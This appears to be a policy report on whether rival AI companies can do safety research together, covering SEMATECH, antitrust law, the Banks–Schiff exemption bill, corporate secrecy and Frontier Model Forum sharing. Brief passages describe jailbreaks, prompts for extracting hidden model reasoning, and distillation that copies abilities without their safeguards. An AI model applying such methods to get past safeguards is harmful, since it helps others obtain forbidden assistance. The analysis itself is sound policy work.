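The American chip industry tried joint research with compulsory contributions. In 1987, when Japanese companies were rapidly gaining market share, 14 American chipmakers founded a consortium called SEMATECH to improve manufacturing technology. Its members included Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid nearly half.

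Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, describe how SEMATECH was funded and staffed. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. About 220 of the 400 technical staff were on loan from members and spent 6 to 30 months at the consortium's site in Austin, Texas. Executives later said that technology spread most easily through this kind of personal contact, which joint projects can offer but published papers can't.

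SEMATECH bought and tested manufacturing equipment, worked on making circuit lines narrower, and passed on what it learned, but it did not design or sell chips. Its members kept competing with their own chips and did most of their research independently. Before SEMATECH, they had been spending about 10 percent of sales on research. Their dues were equivalent to roughly a tenth of that, and less for the largest companies.

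#### The effect on members' research spending

Members' total spending should have risen if SEMATECH mainly got them to pay for research that would otherwise have been neglected, and fallen if it mainly saved them from doing the same work 14 times.

Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of members and non-members, using data on 71 firms from 1970 to 1993. They estimated that membership reduced a firm's research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales. In 1991 that came to roughly $300 million for the members and lowered the whole industry's research spending by about 9 percent. They concluded that the main effect was less duplication. They also surveyed all 14 current and former members, but only five replied. Three reported no effect on their total research spending, and two reported a reduction.

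The size of this effect is doubtful. When Flamm and Wang reran the analysis on the original data, they could not reproduce many of the results. One published estimate of a 1.04-point fall shrank to 0.01 points, although another, of 1.53 points, held up. Some of the 71 firms did not make chips. Flamm and Wang removed some of the unsuitable firms, added others and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates still varied widely. They concluded only that SEMATECH had probably reduced members' spending "somewhat".

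Lower spending is not necessarily bad. If 14 companies each stop paying for the same experiment because a shared laboratory does it once, they know as much as before and have money left over. But the spending figures alone can't show whether this happened. In the two-firm model, firms with small spillovers also spend less when they choose jointly, and in that case less research gets done.

Sharing can also lead to more research. In Flamm and Wang's example, two companies must complete the same preliminary work before developing their own products. Suppose the preliminary work costs $60 million, each product costs another $30 million, and each would bring in $80 million. Alone, a company would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $60 million in total and profits by $20 million. Shared tools for testing AI models could work like this, particularly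 for smaller developers that can't afford to build their own.

The best evidence that members valued SEMATECH is that they contributed more after government funding ended in 1996 than they had before. Intel had earlier put its savings at $200 million to $300 million, in return for paying about $17 million a year. But LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that the consortium had shifted from developing manufacturing processes towards giving grants to equipment makers. Cypress Semiconductor and other small companies said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers.

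For AI companies, the closest equivalent to SEMATECH's work would be common testing tools, methods for monitoring models, and security standards. A joint frontier model would be more like a joint chip design, which SEMATECH's members kept out of the consortium. The comparison is imperfect because chipmakers bought much of their equipment from the same suppliers and could all benefit from improving it, while AI companies build more of their research tools themselves. SEMATECH's members also had a common foreign threat and a government willing to pay half the bill, and they probably would not have agreed on dues so quickly without them.

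## Does competition law stop rival companies from doing research together?

Competition law does not stop rival AI companies from writing papers together or testing each other's released models. The legal risk grows when they exchange unpublished information about future products, and is greatest when they agree to delay a release. Lawyers and companies disagree about how much useful work the legal uncertainty prevents, and no company seems to have named a joint research project that it dropped for antitrust reasons. In July 2026 two US senators proposed an exemption for cooperation against certain AI dangers. It is uncertain whether the exemption survived the negotiations over that year's defence bill.

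### How US courts judge agreements between competitors

Americans call competition law antitrust law. Its main rule on cooperation is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Read literally, this would ban a great many ordinary contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They decide roughly as follows:

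1. The court asks whether separate companies made an agreement. If Anthropic alone decides to delay a model, section 1 does not apply, even if OpenAI later makes the same decision for its own reasons.
2. The court asks whether the agreement is of a kind that almost always harms customers, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market. Such an agreement is illegal per se, meaning in itself, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to good effects.
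3. The court weighs any other agreement under the rule of reason. Whoever brings the case must show harm to competition. The companies can answer with benefits, such as a safer product, and their opponent can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same.

Courts normally judge joint research under the rule of reason. But customers who prove that an antitrust violation caused them a loss can recover three times the amount, and the Justice Department can prosecute per se violations as crimes. A cautious company lawyer may therefore advise against a project that is probably legal.

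In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival close to AGI and start assisting it. This promise shows why it matters whether companies have an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance. The companies would then have an agreement under which one of them stops making a product, and a court might find that it violates section 1.

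### Protection for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Congress passed the first version in 1984, and its supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Under the act, courts must judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The partners may also recover their legal costs if the claim was frivolous.

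The act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so a joint project on interpretability or safety testing could qualify. It does not cover agreements that restrict output. The government publishes the partners' names and the venture's general purpose, which makes the protection unsuitable for a secret project.

Notification may also be too formal for urgent work. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that researchers who find a flaw affecting several companies' models need to contact each other quickly, without first negotiating a contract. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but an answer often takes months. These objections are fair for emergencies but much weaker for a planned two-year study, or for the testing contract that OpenAI and Anthropic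 discussed in 2026, since the companies had lawyers working on a formal agreement anyway.

### The guidelines that nobody has replaced

For more than 24 years, companies could also consult guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in April 2000 on how they assessed collaboration between competitors. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the guidelines covered joint ventures, research agreements and exchanges of information, and described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge. One safety zone applied to research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. OpenAI and Anthropic could have argued that Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI met that condition.

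The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology policy institute ITIF, quotes the agencies' explanation that the text no longer gave "reliable guidance to the public". Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. Later, as chairman, he said in the FTC's announcement of an inquiry into new guidance that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The withdrawal did not change the law, but companies lost an official account of how enforcers would apply it.

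That inquiry began in February 2026. The agencies extended the comment deadline from April to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). They were still working on an update in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *The Prompt* (2026). There is no sign that they had issued a replacement by early December.

In the meantime, companies have had to rely on officials' remarks. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in the February announcement that the law encourages collaborations that help competition. Two months later he said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Neither remark would help a lawyer decide whether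 a particular exchange is legally safe.

### The European rules

American companies must also follow European law when an agreement affects competition in the EU. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It allows an exception for agreements that produce technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary, and enough competition remains.

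A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many research agreements. Competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 percent and every partner gets full access to the final results. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably exceed that share in at least some markets. Their project could still be legal, but they would have to show that it met the general conditions. Partners who limit output or fix prices lose the automatic exemption whatever their market share.

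### Three examples

The rules apply quite differently to three things that AI companies might do together.

| Joint work | Likely treatment in the US | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Co-written paper on interpretability | Rule of reason, and the partners could notify the government for extra protection | Low |
| Exchange of unpublished test results | Rule of reason, with much depending on what the results reveal | Moderate |
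| Agreement to delay a model | Possibly illegal per se, with no protection from the research act | High |

A co-written paper is the safest form of collaboration under competition law. If researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind traced how a small open model does arithmetic and published their method, both companies would still compete on everything they sell, and every other developer could use the result. The companies would create a problem only if they added something to the project, such as a promise not to use the method in their products before a certain date.

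Unpublished test results are harder to judge. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that a certain kind of prompt gets an unreleased model to help with making a pathogen, Anthropic can check its own models for the same fault. But if OpenAI also sends the model's programming scores and launch date, Anthropic learns how much competition to expect and may decide to put off a price cut. Customers would then pay the higher price for longer, even though the companies never discussed prices.

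Enforcers are watching such exchanges in other industries. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes two cases in which the Justice Department filed statements about a company that collects and compares competitors' data. One, in March 2026, concerned turkey producers. So sending results through a third party would not by itself make an exchange legal. Companies would be safer sharing only the fault and the fix, and keeping the information away from staff who set prices or plan releases.

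Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models in 2025 because they feared regulators, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain this choice equally well.

An agreement to delay is the riskiest of the three because it directly limits what customers can buy. If three companies plan to release better models in March but agree to wait until September, their customers have to keep using the older models for six months, and none of the three needs to worry that another will get ahead. This harm is the same whether the companies feared an accident or wanted to save money. Felstead and Just Security both warn that a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output.

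Safety would probably be a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An AI company that wants to wait can still do so alone. It can also join its rivals in asking the government to require a delay, because US law generally protects joint lobbying.

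### Has fear of the law stopped useful work?

Felstead thinks competition law has probably stopped rival companies from doing research together, even though many of the projects would survive a legal challenge. Felstead's 2025 paper quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of collaboration, but it acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries also play a part.

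The most specific evidence concerns distillation. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed signs that Chinese developers had been distilling their models on a large scale. The companies could detect more distillation by comparing suspicious accounts and patterns of use. But Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify it. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", he said, because of antitrust concerns. One likely difficulty is that jointly cutting off certain customers may count as a boycott.

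This is good evidence that the law has delayed security cooperation, though it doesn't show that anyone cancelled a research project. The closest example is the 2026 testing contract, which failed for unknown reasons. Projects that lawyers reject early would leave no public record, so the lack of examples doesn't prove that fear of antitrust law is harmless. On the other hand, a company that doesn't want to help a rival can easily use antitrust law as an excuse.

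In September 2026, during OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. According to Claims Journal, he compared their work to cooperation between airlines. His statement suggests that OpenAI considered the talks legal, but a company taking part in such talks would be very unlikely to say otherwise.

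Lehane and Felstead may also have had different activities in mind. Companies can discuss common safety tests without agreeing when to release their models. Lehane's comparison with airlines fits the tests better, because an airline that learns about a faulty part from a competitor can fix its planes and keep flying. Agreeing on release dates would be more like airlines agreeing to cancel flights, which is a much less reassuring comparison.

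### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, and Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the Senate on 23 July. Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House. In the announcement by Sen. Jim Banks (2026), both senators stressed the need to stop China from stealing American technology. But the bill also covers dangers from AI models themselves. It lists six risks:

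- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself or other AI in a way that could lead to any of the harms above
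- unauthorised access that could lead to such harm, or that benefits one of the four countries.

Companies could exchange information about these risks and lend each other staff, software or hardware. They would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, though an insubstantial part of the activity could serve other purposes. A company that received help would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it.

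Under the bill, companies could even agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. They would first have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. The sponsors' summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), says companies must give notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill itself requires notice only for delays and other limits on AI.

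If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they met the conditions. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop the cooperation if it was likely to increase the listed risks overall, even if the companies had meant well.

The exemption would cover only part of what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Its list includes their tests of whether models would help with biological weapons or engage in secret sabotage, but not their tests for flattery and false facts. This gap matters little for released models because the legal risk is already low. The exclusive-purpose rule could cause more trouble, since safety methods often improve products too. Preference learning improved both safety and products, and a company that shared a similar method today might struggle to prove that security was its only real purpose.

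#### Would agency guidance be enough?

The bill follows a precedent from cybersecurity. In April 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies remained uneasy, since officials can't promise that customers or state governments won't sue. Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. An article in Just Security argues that AI companies need the same two steps. Its writers are not neutral, because they work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

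The 2015 law also shows that an exemption may not last. As of June 2026, Congress had not agreed on a long-term renewal, partly because of political objections, according to Roll Call.

Google publicly supported the AI bill. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, John Connell, one of its vice presidents, said the bill would give the industry "clear rules of the road". In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts that November, asking specifically about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. The case for an exemption is strongest for this kind of coordination, because new guidance could reassure companies about sharing test results but could not make an illegal delay legal.

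### Could an exemption hide collusion?

An exemption would also be easiest to abuse if it covered agreements to delay. Suppose three leading companies are losing money on a race to release new models. They could agree to wait six months, cite the danger of self-improving AI, and save a great deal on computing. The danger might also be real, which would make it hard for a court to determine their motives. Their notice to the government would be confidential, so customers and competitors might never learn of the agreement.

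The bill states that the part of the exemption covering shared information and assistance does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market. It includes no such statement for the part covering delays. Companies that agreed on a delay would still have to prove that its only purpose was security, which should rule out most open abuse. But a court would have less explicit guidance on delays, the more dangerous kind of agreement.

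The bill could also hurt smaller companies, because it would let companies agree to limit any "artificial intelligence", not only their own. Cloud providers might claim that this covers an agreement to refuse computing power to a developer that releases its model weights, if they think the model could help someone build a weapon. A court might well reject that reading, but a small developer could run out of money before the case ended. Shared safety requirements could also favour large companies that can afford the tests.

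Just Security replies that any developer could use the exemption, including startups that can't afford long legal reviews, and considers abuse highly unlikely. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026), commenting on the planned guidelines, asked the agencies to protect startups another way, by using thresholds based on market power. Startups would fall well below these thresholds, so large companies would face most of the scrutiny. The firm has an interest in that outcome because it invests in startups.

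Enforcers were sceptical in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman and Musk had quickly endorsed it. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits. Another US official was more open and wanted to hear details of safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. As that title indicates, Europe's top enforcer thought competition itself reduced risk.

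AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", or building an advantage that keeps competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The criticism has some force against a broad exemption, but less against the part of the Banks–Schiff bill that would let companies warn each other about a dangerous fault.

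### The bill's status in December 2026

The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (2026). Another tracker, PolicyRisk (2026), listed no roll-call votes on it in August. Its supporters could move faster by adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Latta had proposed similar wording for the House version of that bill in June, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

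In mid-September Claims Journal, citing an unnamed source, reported that the Banks–Schiff proposal was now part of the defence bill. The journal gave any AI proposal only a slim chance of passing by the end of the year. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption's place in the bill was no longer certain.

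The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Its short announcement does not mention the exemption, and the earlier reports do not show whether it stayed in the text.

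## What do companies withhold, and what do they share only with each other?

Frontier AI companies keep most details of how they train their best models secret. They still publish a lot of safety research, but Google DeepMind has reportedly begun to delay papers that could help competitors, and OpenAI has reportedly grown reluctant to release work on the economic harm AI may do. Six American companies also exchange warnings about attacks and dangerous abilities through the Frontier Model Forum. In 2026 three of them used the forum to look for Chinese competitors copying their models. Outsiders know what kinds of information the members may share, but can't check how much they share or how well the sharing works.

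### How secrecy about training became normal

OpenAI's 2018 paper on the first GPT model gave the number of layers and described the training text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave test results but almost nothing about how OpenAI had made the model. It described GPT-4 as a transformer trained on public and licensed data, then further trained with preference learning. OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power, the training method and how it had assembled the data. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons.

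OpenAI did not say which details were commercially sensitive and which were dangerous. It planned to share more with outside advisers, who could help it weigh both concerns against the scientific value of openness. Anthropic later gave the same two reasons for not disclosing the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

By 2026 it was normal for frontier companies to withhold technical details about their models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training, which has kept rising. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but they are poor evidence about the newest models because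 the frontier companies have stopped reporting theirs.

### Google DeepMind's stricter review of papers

Google DeepMind's secrecy about how it trains its products has reportedly spread to its research papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish studies about AI. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could exploit and results that made its Gemini model look bad. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

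According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the company replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. The company did not deny the embargo in that reply.

A six-month embargo can cover most of the period in which a new method gives its owner an advantage, even though the paper eventually comes out. DeepSeek, for example, published how to train a reasoning model only four months after OpenAI announced its own reasoning model.

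Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, called the change "the end of an era of openness" in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily. Her description seems too strong for safety research. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a frank account of why sparse autoencoders had disappointed it. But the account did Gemini no harm, because it criticised a research method that rivals also used.

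Researchers at Zeki Data, a British firm, think the new publication rules may have made Google DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. The firm uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. It estimates that Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026.

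The evidence for this is thin. Current and former employees told Nolan about low morale, better pay elsewhere and the appeal of shares in companies that were about to go public. A quarter of those who left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, which publishes a lot of interpretability research but is also secretive about how it trains Claude. Someone who mainly wanted to publish new training methods would have little reason to move there.

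### What the transparency scores and paper counts show

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure what AI developers disclose. It scores each company on 100 indicators, such as whether the company describes its training data, states how much computing power it used, and reports how people use the model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

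Six companies have appeared in every edition. Among these six, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025 and OpenAI fell from second to fifth, according to Stanford University (2025). AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first.

The average fell partly because the 2025 edition of the index changed some indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all finished in the bottom half. But some companies clearly disclosed less. Meta, whose 2023 LLaMA paper had named the source of each borrowed idea, published no technical report for Llama 4. Google published its Gemini 2.5 report so late that British lawmakers asked about its public commitments. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) accused the industry of "withholding key information".

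A company with a low score may still share useful research with its rivals. DeepSeek scored in the bottom half in the same year that several competitors adopted its published training method. And a company could raise its score by releasing figures on how customers use its model, which would be useful to the public but would not help another developer build anything.

Counts of papers come closer to measuring shared research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 (about 12 percent) dealt with safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on pre-release work, such as alignment and testing. Delaney and colleagues had counted 80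 safety papers over about two and a half years, using a narrower definition and only three companies.

Neither count shows how much the companies withheld, because nobody outside them knows how much research they finished. If a company completes 25 safety studies one year and publishes 20, then completes 60 the next year and publishes 30, its count of papers rises by half while the share it publishes falls from 80 to 50 percent. Safety teams have grown quickly, so something like this could well have happened.

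### How can an outsider tell commercial secrecy from caution?

Companies have at least three reasons to withhold research. They may want to keep an advantage, prevent misuse or avoid embarrassment.

| Withheld information | What others could do with it | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a model already on sale | Rivals could estimate what it costs to run | Commercial |
| A new training method | Rivals could copy it, including careless ones | Mostly commercial, partly safety |
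| A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards | Anyone could get help that the developer has forbidden | Safety |
| A comparison in which the company's own model does badly | Customers could choose another model | Reputation |

Who gets to see withheld information is a good clue to why a company withholds it. A company worried about misuse has little reason to hide a dangerous prompt from responsible rivals, whose models may have the same fault. A company worried about competition will hide information from rivals first, although it might show it to an auditor who has promised confidentiality.

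How long a company keeps something secret can also suggest why. OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-4's size, even though far more capable models have been on sale for years and some are free to download. Even if publishing it was dangerous in 2023, the number can hardly help anyone build a dangerous model now, though competitors might still learn something from it about OpenAI's costs or methods. A fixed six-month embargo also looks commercial. It can protect a lead over competitors, which shrinks with time anyway, but a delay for safety would more naturally last until developers had fixed the problem.

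Google DeepMind reportedly held back some work that fits neither explanation. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, this included studies in which Google's own models did worse, which suggests concern for Gemini's reputation. It also included research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, though the reason is less obvious because publishing it would have embarrassed a competitor. Google may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel or give OpenAI time to fix the faults.

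OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its economic research. Wired's sources said the company had become more reluctant to release work on the economic downsides of AI, and at least two employees reportedly left over such restrictions. *Former OpenAI employees say they left because the company was ‘too restrictive’* reports that one of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI. Neither safety nor trade secrecy is a convincing reason to withhold estimates of job losses, since they would not help anyone build a weapon or a better chatbot. But these accounts come from unhappy former employees, and OpenAI may have had doubts about the quality of the work.

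None of these clues is conclusive, because a company can have two reasons at once. Its leaders may sincerely believe that publishing a training method would speed up a dangerous race, but withholding it also protects their profits. Outsiders should be most sceptical when a company gives safety as its reason but won't show the material even to independent assessors under a confidentiality agreement.

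### What the members of the Frontier Model Forum share

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

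- **Vulnerabilities and other flaws** that attackers could exploit, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who may be behind the attempts and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, skill at cyberattacks, and the ability of a model to act on its own.

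The agreement also restricts what a member may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all connected with safety or security. If Anthropic told OpenAI about a new jailbreak, for example, OpenAI could add it to its tests or use it to generate examples for training GPT models to refuse, but could not use it for general product development. Safety uses are easier to separate from product development when the information is a jailbreak than when it is a detailed description of what a rival's unreleased model can do.

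Most alignment and interpretability research seems to fall outside the agreement, which covers flaws, threats and dangerous abilities. A company that discovers a better way to train an honest model will normally publish it or keep it to itself. Everyday faults such as flattery and false facts, which OpenAI and Anthropic looked for in each other's models in 2025, don't clearly fit either. The Forum calls the scope "deliberately narrow" and argues that it gets useful information to the teams that need it. Members mostly exchange warnings, and only occasionally what could be called joint research.

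The Forum has not published a deadline for reporting dangerous abilities, or a threshold like the one Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023. Because sharing is voluntary, a member can apparently stay silent about an unreleased model without breaking the agreement.

#### What has come out of it

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It said it had also briefed researchers at other members on lessons from Anthropic's publications on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse. It had used the shared information to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful biology and cyber work. The Forum planned to extend the exchange to companies outside its membership and to share some materials that were "too sensitive to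 release publicly".

The public mostly gets general advice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists eight short briefs and five technical reports between the signing of the agreement and the end of July 2026. They cover subjects such as biosafety thresholds, security for AI agents, and how to test models for dangerous knowledge in several languages. It is hard to tell which drew on private warnings and which the Forum's members could have written without them. The Forum has also allocated more than $10 million for research and evaluations by outside researchers, who can publish what they find.

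### Sharing evidence of distillation

Companies often use distillation legitimately, for instance to train a small, cheap "student" model on the outputs of their own large "teacher" model. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses "adversarial" to mean copying by outsiders, which is often covert and against the teacher's terms of use. The student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, so it may help with a cyberattack that the teacher would refuse to assist.

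The most valuable thing to copy is the teacher model's written reasoning. Companies usually hide the full text from customers, but a copier can try to extract it with cleverly worded prompts. A copier can also ask the model to improve a piece of reasoning, or to mark an answer and explain every step of the marking. Ordinary customers make similar requests, so companies find it hard to tell which ones come from copiers. Hiding the reasoning also prevents independent safety researchers from studying it.

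Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. It cited people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration rare.

The companies had a practical reason to cooperate. Chinese developers spread their requests across several providers to avoid detection, and switch routes automatically when one provider blocks access, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each investigate only when they see more than 50,000 suspicious requests from one source. A developer that sent 30,000 to each company would not trigger an investigation. If the companies compared payment details or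 network addresses, they could discover that all 90,000 requests came from the same source.

But such a comparison involves customer data, which makes lawyers nervous. The government's 2014 assurance about sharing information on cyber threats made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington national security think tank, argues that this exception has made AI companies cautious. In July 2025, the Trump administration proposed a government-led centre for sharing information on AI threats, but in February 2026 a senior official said there was no timeline for setting it up.

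The cooperation may have been limited. In June, two months after the Bloomberg story, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, was still calling for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Export controls matter because they can restrict sending technical information abroad, and Google DeepMind is based in London. The companies may have shared signs of copying without agreeing on any joint response.

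The accusations have become more specific. The agencies' September 2026 advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes how they obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, some through resellers that hide the customer's identity. At the end of that month, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The companies' private exchange may have helped produce this evidence, but there is no public sign that it did.

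The American companies also have money at stake. Chinese models are often cheaper than theirs or free, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful models with downloadable weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies that keep their weights closed stand to benefit if such models face more scrutiny. This doesn't make the accusations false, and three government agencies support them, but it helps explain why rivals were willing to work together on this particular problem. Each was protecting its own investment without having to reveal how it trained its models.

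### Private exchange compared with publication

Anyone with suitable computers can check a result if the researchers publish their method and models. Those who reproduced emergent misalignment in Alibaba's Qwen models released both, for instance. The Forum reports that shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but only its members can judge whether that is true, and they have little reason to contradict a claim that reflects well on all six.

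Members also get most of the benefit. A jailbreak that works on Claude may well work on a model from Mistral or a small startup, but neither company receives the warning. Publishing it would inform them, along with universities and competitors in China, but would also inform people who want to use the jailbreak.

Computer security researchers commonly handle this problem by telling a program's maker about a flaw in private, waiting for a repair, and then publishing. The Forum's early briefings on Anthropic's jailbreaks resemble the first step. The method works less well for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't update copies that people already have. A published attack on such a model could remain usable for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

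Some things should stay private for a long time, including prompts that get models to help with weapons, unrepaired flaws, and customers' data. There is also a good case for keeping some test questions secret, because a list of the most revealing questions about pathogens could guide someone who wanted to make one, and a model that has seen the questions in training may pass the test without being safe. Companies rarely have a safety reason to withhold a general method for finding flaws, or the news that a popular safeguard doesn't work.

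The Forum publishes examples of the kinds of information its members share, but not how many warnings they send each year, how many of those warnings lead another company to find the same fault, or how long repairs take. Publishing these figures could make the exchange easier to judge without revealing anything dangerous.

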